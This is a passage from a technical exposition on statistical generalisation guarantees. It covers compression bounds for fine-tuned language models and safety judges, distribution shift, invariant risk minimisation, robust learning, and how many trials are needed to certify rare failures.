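The updates in the experiments are longer than 100 bits, but the samples are also much larger. Scoring 64 answers to every prompt would take a lot of compute, so Zhu and colleagues score the student on 4,096 randomly chosen prompts, which adds 2.2 points to the penalty. The table shows the results of their formula for each task, in percentage points.

| Task | Prompts | Bits in the update | Penalty for the update | Total penalty |
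| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.7 | 6.0 |

The guaranteed accuracies are 6 to 11 points below the students' measured accuracies and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. The students reach 84 to 97 per cent of their teachers' accuracy, and the students' updates are on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teachers'.

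The mathematics update contains about one bit for every 59 prompts, far too few to store the answers. If the base model has not seen the prompts, the student's improvement must therefore come from something that applies to many prompts at once, though not necessarily better reasoning. In the database task, for example, the checker accepts only answers in a prescribed format, and the base model gets only about 4 per cent right. Part of the gain may come from learning the format, and a short update might be enough for that.

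The certificate covers the rounded student, not the teacher, and applies only to new prompts from the same distribution as the sample. An answer counts as "correct" if the checking program accepts it.

### Pre-training as the prior

The prior gives high probability to short updates of a particular base model. A user who started from a randomly initialised network could use the same prior over updates and the same 7,500 prompts, with the same 7.4-point penalty for 100 bits, but no 100-bit update is likely to make that network solve mathematical problems. Pre-training makes it plausible that the small class contains a good model, though the theorem cannot guarantee this before the user has trained and scored one.

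David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) provide evidence in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* that the number of bits needed to store a fine-tuning update depends on the base model as well as the data. They trained LoRA updates on the same three datasets with each of seven base models, compressed the updates in steps and looked for the smallest file that kept 90 per cent of the improvement on held-out data. The file sizes differed substantially between base models, and the ranking of the datasets by size also changed, so a dataset has no fixed description length of its own.

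Compression can also improve an update. David and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematical problems paired with explanations from other problems. Its accuracy on a standard test fell from 77.6 to 23.7 per cent, but heavily compressing the same update raised it to 82.9 per cent. Such cases are unusual. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, distillation and rounding together lowered accuracy.

The guarantee requires the base model to be independent of the sample. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) point out in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* that it need not be independent of the distribution. Short updates are useful because the base model may already have learned from millions of other mathematical problems, including problems from the same source.

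The bound can fail if the pre-training data included the sample. In the extreme case, the base model has memorised the answers to all 7,500 prompts, and a 100-bit update makes it output them. The accuracy on the sample is then 100 per cent, and the formula appears to guarantee more than 90 per cent on new prompts, even though the model may get them all wrong. The theorem doesn't apply here because the prior depends on the sample. A low score before fine-tuning doesn't rule this out, because a short update might be enough to bring out answers the base model already contains.

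If the user knows that a randomly chosen tenth of the prompts leaked, they can drop those prompts, which leaves 6,750 and raises the penalty from 7.4 to 7.8 points. Unrecorded overlap is harder to deal with. The samples used by Zhu and colleagues include public collections of mathematical problems and widely used benchmarks, some of them years older than the base model, Qwen3.5-4B, which came out in February 2026. The model may well have been trained on some of these prompts. Lamb and colleagues write that they are not aware of any such overlap for their own benchmarks, but this does not establish that there is none.

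### A held-out test is usually tighter

A held-out test needs no penalty for the length of the update. If the 4,096 scored prompts had played no part in training, Hoeffding's inequality would put the student's accuracy at most 1.9 points below its measured score, with 95 per cent confidence. The compression bound allows a gap of 6 to 11 points. A held-out test would also have been easy to arrange, because each training run took 200 steps of 64 prompts and so used at most 12,800 prompts, less than 3 per cent of the mathematics sample.

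The compression bound is more attractive when labelled data are scarce, because every example can be used for both training and certification. Lamb and colleagues study this case using language models that judge whether another model's response is safe. Their smallest updates have one adjustable number per layer. For a model with 32 layers and two bits per number, the update takes 64 bits, plus 16 bits for a scale that all layers share. The table gives their results for Qwen3Guard 8B as percentages, at 95 per cent confidence.

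| Dataset | Examples | Guaranteed limit on error, small update | Test error, small update | Test error, standard LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egida | 792 | 36.0 | 15.8 | 9.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 26.5 | 14.3 | 10.7 |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8 | 15.1 | 11.2 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9 | 16.2 | 14.1 |

A bound of 36 per cent from 792 examples is informative but probably not good enough for a safety system. On the two small datasets, a held-out test gave a tighter bound once Lamb and colleagues set aside about 10 per cent of the examples, or roughly 80 for Egida. On Aegis, 1 per cent was enough. Using all the data therefore has an advantage only when the user can spare very few examples.

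The compression bound still holds if a user compares many updates on the same data and then chooses one, whereas the same selection would weaken a guarantee from a test set. The user also knows the penalty for a given number of bits before training, and can use it to decide how small the update must be.

Lamb and colleagues add that a held-out test does not show why a model generalises, since it gives the same guarantee to an update of a thousand bits and one of a million if both have the same test error. But their own results limit how much update length can explain. The standard LoRA updates take between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on BeaverTails, and the bounds for them are vacuous on every dataset, yet they have lower test errors than the small updates in every row of the table. A short description is enough to ensure a small gap between training error and risk, but the standard LoRA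 models have long descriptions and still do well on new data.

### Prompts, sparse features and surrogates

A user can also leave the model unchanged and vary only its instruction. The hypothesis is then a piece of text, and a language model can supply the prior by assigning that text a probability. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, use this approach to find an instruction for detecting hate speech. Their language model gives the question "Does this input contain hate speech?" a probability that corresponds to 57 bits without context, and 39 bits when the model is first given a short description of the task.

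With this description as context, their search found the instruction "Is this hate speech?", which takes 25 bits. With 160 examples, the bound limits its error to 46.8 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, while its test error was 11.2 per cent. A longer instruction, chosen only for accuracy, took 120 bits and had a vacuous bound, although its test error was only 14.1 per cent. Madras and colleagues caution that these differences in test error are within the margin of uncertainty. A held-out test with 160 examples would have a margin of only 8.5 points. Their bound requires that the model supplying the prior has not seen the labelled comments, which come from a public dataset.

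Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal base their certificate on a model's internal activity. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs this activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They replace the original activity with the reconstruction and limit the dictionary to P of its m features. The penalty then depends on P ln(em/P), an upper bound on the logarithm of the number of ways to choose those P features. A further term covers the difference in loss between the original model and the model that uses the reconstruction.

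For GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B, this bound becomes non-vacuous with about 50,000 text samples. But the language model and the autoencoder are both fixed before the certification data come in. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the model would give a tighter bound, but defend theirs as linking generalisation to the structure of the model's representations. The bound does not establish this link, because a fixed model would have a small gap on fresh samples even if its activity were not sparse.

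Bazinet and colleagues leave the network unchanged and bound its error through a simpler surrogate, as in the linear example with ten million irrelevant features. They measure how often the two models disagree on fresh inputs, which need no labels, rather than calculating it from knowledge of the distribution. Suppose the surrogate's error is certified to be at most 12 per cent, and the two models disagree on 3 per cent of 10,000 unlabelled messages. If we add 1.2 percentage points to the disagreement rate to allow for chance, the original network errs on at most 16.2 per cent of messages. If each bound has a 5 per cent chance of failing, this result holds with probability at least 90 per cent.

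This method suits problems where inputs are easy to collect but hard to label. In medical diagnosis, for example, someone could use it to certify a teacher through its compressed student. For the tasks studied by Zhu and colleagues, a program can check any answer for which a reference or a set of tests exists, so scoring the teacher directly on new prompts would be simpler.

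## Training on one distribution and predicting on another

Every guarantee so far applies to fresh examples from the distribution that produced the training sample. Even the adversary who adds correctly labelled messages to the sample does not change the distribution of future mail. In practice, that distribution changes when a firm gains customers, spammers try new tricks, or someone installs the filter at a different firm. Without an assumption that connects the old and new distributions, low risk on the old one does not guarantee low risk on the new one.

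A held-out test cannot reveal that a model will fail on data from a different source if the test examples come from the same source as the training data. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) that researchers often create this situation themselves by shuffling their data. The original NIST handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, the popular version, mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would resemble each other. This made the i.i.d. assumption more accurate but discarded information about which patterns hold across groups of writers.

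### Cows, camels and coloured digits

Suppose most photographs of cows show green pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts. A network can reach a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then misclassifies a cow photographed on a sandy beach.

Arjovsky and colleagues built a version of this problem in which every probability is known. They gave images of the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and images of 5 to 9 the label 1, then reversed each label with probability 25 per cent. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label 80 per cent of the time in one training set and 90 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent of the time in the test set. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The first two rows follow from these probabilities, and the others are results for trained networks.

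| Rule or network | Training | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the colour | 85 | 10 |
| Follow the shape | 75 | 75 |
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8 | 66.9 |

On fresh images with the training colours, the best possible rule follows colour even when shape disagrees, and it is right 85 per cent of the time. The ERM network's 87.4 per cent therefore includes some memorised noise, but the network has found essentially the right rule for the distribution it was trained on, which is all its guarantee covers. On the test images, the same rule does much worse than a coin toss, and more training data would only make ERM more likely to choose it.

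Converting the images to greyscale restricts the hypothesis class to rules that ignore colour. This lowers the test error by more than 50 percentage points, although it raises the training error. But only someone who already knows that the colours will change has a reason to prefer the smaller class.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a taxonomy that classes this as a correlation shift, in which a misleading link between a feature and the label weakens or reverses. In a diversity shift, the new inputs come from a region the training data didn't cover, although the process that generates the data stays the same. For example, a network trained on photographs may have to classify cartoons. Hypotheses with the same training error may classify the cartoons differently, and the sample can't show which is right, as with the unseen messages in the no-free-lunch theorem.

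### A bound that connects two distributions

Let L(h) be the risk of a hypothesis on the training distribution D, and L′(h) its risk on a later distribution D′. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every h in H satisfies

> L′(h) ≤ L(h) + dist + λ.

The distance dist is the largest difference, over all pairs of hypotheses in H, between how often the two disagree on inputs from D and how often they disagree on inputs from D′. λ is the lowest value of L(g) + L′(g) over all hypotheses g in H.

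The proof compares h with this g. Write Δ and Δ′ for the rates at which h and g disagree under the two distributions. If h is wrong about a message, then either g is wrong too or the two disagree, and they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. Hence

> L′(h) ≤ L′(g) + Δ′ ≤ L′(g) + Δ + dist ≤ L′(g) + L(g) + L(h) + dist.

A spam filter with two features shows how both extra terms depend on H. Suppose half of all mail is spam. In the training data, a filter that marks mail containing the word *lottery* as spam classifies 90 per cent of messages correctly, and one that marks mail sent at night as spam classifies 95 per cent correctly. The two filters err independently. Later, spammers switch to office hours and newsletters go out at night, so the night filter's accuracy falls to 5 per cent, while the word filter's is unchanged. The table compares three classes, each of which also contains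 its filters' reversed versions. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Filters in H | Training risk of ERM's choice | dist | λ | Limit on later risk | Actual later risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word | 10 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Night | 5 | 0 | 100 | 105 | 95 |
| Word and night | 5 | 72 | 20 | 97 | 95 |

If the class contains both filters, the distance reflects the change, because the filters used to disagree on 14 per cent of messages and now disagree on 86 per cent. If the class contains only the night filter, the distance is zero. Half of the mail still arrives at night, so the inputs look the same as before, and the whole change is in λ.

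The user can estimate the distance without labels, for instance by training a classifier to tell old messages from new ones, but this may take a lot of messages. For linear filters with ten features, the published bound adds about 60 percentage points to allow for sampling error with 10,000 unlabelled messages from each period, and about 7 points with a million from each.

λ cannot be determined from unlabelled mail, however much is available. If the night filter had stayed as good as before, λ for its class would be 10 instead of 100, and the inputs would have exactly the same distribution. Adding the word feature does not solve the problem, because the user can then see that the two features agree less often than before, but not which one's relationship to the label has changed. If the word filter had become wrong 90 per cent of the time and the night filter had stayed the same, the unlabelled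 mail would again look identical, and ERM's choice would still err on only 5 per cent of it.

Ben-David and colleagues assume no specific relationship between the two distributions, so their bounds are relative to a benchmark predictor. A user who relies on these bounds has to assume that a single hypothesis in H does well on both distributions, which is a stronger assumption than that H suits the training data.

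A few labels from the new distribution help a great deal. With 100 labelled new messages, Hoeffding's inequality gives the night filter's new error rate to within 14 percentage points, which is enough to reject it. The new labels can also be used in training. Ben-David and colleagues minimise α times the error on new examples plus 1 − α times the error on old ones. This weighted risk differs from the risk on the new distribution by at most (1 − α)(dist + λ), so a larger α reduces the harm from outdated data but relies more on a small sample. In their experiments on sentiment classification, intermediate values of α did better than using only old data, using only new data, or weighting all examples equally.

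### Looking for patterns that stay the same

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted to avoid unstable patterns without seeing the new distribution. Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), uses training data from several environments, such as different hospitals or the two sets of coloured digits. It looks for a representation of the inputs on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every environment. The practical version minimises

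> Σ_e [ L_e(f) + c × (slope of L_e(w × f) at w = 1)² ]

where f is the network's score, L_e is its expected loss in environment e, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The slope is zero only if making all the scores slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss in that environment.

With the coloured digits, this penalises colour because no single score for it is optimal in both training sets. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the best score for colour is ln(80/20), or 1.39, in the set where it is right 80 per cent of the time, and ln(90/10), or 2.20, in the set where it is right 90 per cent of the time. Shape is right 75 per cent of the time in both sets, so a score of ln(75/25), or 1.10, is optimal in each.

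Instead of assuming i.i.d. data, the method assumes that the environments share a stable relationship and differ enough to expose the unstable ones. For linear models with d inputs and a representation of rank r, the theorem requires more than d − r + d/r environments, or more than seven when d = 10 and r = 5. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a version for nonlinear models, although two environments were enough in their experiment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports failures of the practical version on variants of the coloured digits, most clearly when colour is the stable feature and shape is the unstable one.

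### Whether methods built for shift beat ERM

Many researchers have proposed methods for learning from several environments, or domains, to predict in a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight of these methods with ERM on seven image datasets. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the others, tried 20 settings for each method and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. When they chose settings by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0 per cent on the hidden domains and the best alternative averaged 67.2. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of their three selection rules.

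Their results for the coloured digits, averaged over the choice of hidden domain, depended heavily on how they chose the settings. IRM reached 70.2 per cent accuracy and ERM 58.5 when they used labelled images from the hidden domain. IRM's advantage disappeared when they used held-out images from the training domains instead, with IRM at 51.8 and ERM at 52.0. Colour predicts well on those images, so this selection rule favours networks that use it.

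Newer benchmarks support a more qualified conclusion. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, May 2026) compared ERM with eight specialised methods for data that combine video, sound, text or vibration. The study trained 7,402 networks for 95 tasks. The table gives average accuracies in per cent on the hidden domains. The column for general models shows results for the better of two families of pre-trained vision-language models, which the study applied without training them on the task.

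| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | General model | Trained on the hidden domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures | 68.9 | 71.0 | 91.1 | 92.8 |
| Actions in kitchens | 59.8 | 64.9 | 39.7 | 71.1 |
| Motor faults | 69.9 | 78.2 | not tested | 99.9 |
| Sentiment | 65.6 | 66.6 | not tested | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal. That fits the sentiment results but seems too harsh for motor faults, where the best method beats ERM by more than eight points. It is hard to know which method to use, because the one that did best on kitchen actions did worse than ERM on motor faults. Pre-training on web data nearly closed the gap for cartoons, which are common on the web, but did little for kitchen scenes filmed from the cook's point of view. The general model tested dates from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

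Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, ran 410,400 experiments on recognising activities such as walking from a phone's motion sensors. None of twelve alternative training objectives significantly beat ERM overall. The best combinations of changes gained 2.9 percentage points on data from a new collection and 4.9 when the phone was in a new position on the body. Both used a refined version of ERM with a modified network architecture. Selecting networks by their accuracy on the training domains captured only 53 and 26 per cent, respectively, of the gain that selection on the hidden domain would have allowed.

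*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls ERM's success on pooled data "a persistent puzzle". Arjovsky and colleagues suggest a partial answer. When people label images by looking at them, the relationship between image and label tends to stay the same everywhere, so ERM has a good chance of success. That relationship may change when the label comes from another source, as when a network predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray. ERM's success is also only relative to other methods, and the kitchen network is still only about 60 per cent accurate in a new kitchen.

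Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe the i.i.d. assumption and every alternative to it as untestable, which is true before deployment. After deployment, a user who keeps labelling a random sample of the new inputs can find out that an assumption has failed, though only after some errors have happened.

### Minimising the worst risk over nearby distributions

ERM can also choose a rule that performs badly in some of the domains it was trained on. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example with two rules. One errs on 30 per cent of inputs in every domain, while the other is perfect in half of the domains and errs on 50 per cent of inputs in the rest. ERM picks the second rule because its average error is only 25 per cent. A user who needs an acceptable result in every hospital would want the first rule, and could select it by minimising the highest risk across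 domains instead of the average.

The robust method also fails on the coloured digits. It selects a classifier that follows colour, because even in the worse of the two training sets, following colour gives an error of 20 per cent, while following shape gives 25 per cent.

Distributionally robust ERM protects against a larger set of distributions. It minimises the worst risk over every distribution within a certain distance ρ of the training data. One common choice allows an opponent to multiply the probability of each labelled example by a factor r, as long as the average of (r − 1)²/2 is at most ρ. If a classifier has an ordinary risk of p, its worst-case risk is

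> p + √(2ρp(1 − p))

as long as p is below 1/(1 + 2ρ), and 100 per cent otherwise. For ρ = 0.5, an ordinary risk of 15 per cent becomes 51 per cent, 1 per cent becomes 11 per cent, and 0.01 per cent becomes 1 per cent. Rare errors grow by the largest factor, because the opponent can make them much more common at little cost.

The worst-case risk depends only on p and never falls as p rises. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) concludes from this that, for the 0/1 loss, minimising the robust risk is essentially the same as minimising the ordinary risk. For the coloured digits, the set includes the test distribution once ρ reaches 2.2, but the robust method still selects the colour rule. The colour rule's worst-case risk is then 90 per cent, while the shape rule's is 100 per cent because the set also contains a distribution in which every label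 contradicts the shape.

The amount of data needed does change. In August 2026, Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, showed that ordinary ERM needs nearly the lowest possible number of examples to come within ε of the best worst-case risk. For the distance above, that number in the realizable setting is of the order

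> max(1/ε, ρ/ε²) × (d + ln(1/δ)).

To keep the worst-case risk at 1 per cent with ρ = 0.5, the ordinary risk has to be about 0.01 per cent, and learning a rule that accurate takes roughly 100 times as much data. In the agnostic setting, the number of examples needed still grows like 1/ε², whereas the earlier upper bound grew like 1/ε⁴. Other distances penalise large factors less and can require more data, up to 1/ε³ for one distance in the same family.

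The choice of set is another assumption about future data. A small set may leave out the distribution that occurs, and a large one can make every rule look useless. Sets of this type also contain only reweighted versions of the training distribution, so if cows on beaches had probability zero in training, they have probability zero under every distribution in the set, whatever ρ is.

### What a low average leaves open

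Even if the distribution never changes, the user cannot work out from a risk of 0.1 per cent which messages the filter gets wrong. The errors could be spread thinly over all mail, or they could include every message from one customer who sends a thousandth of it. In general, a group that makes up a share s of the inputs can have an error rate of up to L(h)/s. If that customer's share later grows to 10 per cent, the filter's risk also rises to 10 per cent, although the filter classifies each message as before.

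The risk also doesn't measure how bad the errors are, because the 0/1 loss counts them all equally. A user can assign a higher loss to a missed court summons, but the margin in Hoeffding's inequality grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. If the worst error counts as much as a million ordinary ones, the 1.4-point margin for a single filter and 10,000 test messages becomes about 14,000 ordinary errors per message, which is too wide to be useful.

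For very costly errors, the user may want to bound their frequency directly. Suppose a system must fail at most once in a million uses. If its true failure rate is higher than that, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is below (1 − 0.000001)^n. For 95 per cent confidence, this has to be at most 5 per cent:

> n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 2,995,731.

So the user needs about three million trials without a failure. At a thousand trials a day, that takes more than eight years. One failure raises the required total to about 4.7 million trials. If the user also uses the trials to pick the system from 1,000 candidates, the union bound requires 9.9 million trials without a failure.

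The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the distribution the system will meet in use, and that nobody modifies the system in the meantime. Three million trials in a simulator bound the failure rate only in the simulator. If the trials are variations on a thousand scenarios, they provide much less evidence than three million independent trials would. Any update creates a new hypothesis, so strictly the count has to start again.

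A failure rate of one in a million may also be too high. At that rate, a system used ten million times a day would fail about ten times a day. Neyman's long-run defence of frequentist guarantees assumes a user who survives occasional errors and carries on, so it offers little reassurance where a single failure would be a catastrophe. In that case, the user needs both a low average risk and reasons to believe that failures will be recoverable, such as a person who can reverse a decision or a physical limit on the damage.

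### When predictions change the data

Using a model can change the distribution it predicts on. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, call this performativity and give the example of epidemiological models that inform decisions about when to lift a lockdown. If the decision changes how people behave, later infections no longer follow the pattern in the model's training data.

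A spam filter has the same problem. Suppose half of all mail is spam, 92 per cent of spam contains the word *lottery*, and no legitimate message does. A filter that blocks the word has a risk of 4 per cent. Once it is in use, spammers notice that their messages don't arrive, and soon only 10 per cent of spam contains the word. The filter's risk is now 45 per cent. Three million trials before the launch could not have revealed this, because spammers did not yet have a reason to change.

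Running ERM again on recent mail yields a filter suited to the spam written to get past the previous filter, and spammers can then adapt to the new one. If the filter deletes what it blocks, users also cannot correct its mistakes on those messages, and the next training sample may be misleading because it contains only mail that the old filter let through.

Researchers have developed methods for predicting such changes or finding a stable point at which they stop, but Grote and colleagues note that these methods are proven to work only under stylised conditions. They write that robustness in practice comes from trial and error, which combines knowledge of the field, tests on data from elsewhere and continual retraining. How much loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on the consequences of an error. A firm can try out a new spam filter on live mail and replace it a week later, but a hospital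 that tested a diagnostic system this way would discover its errors through harm to patients.
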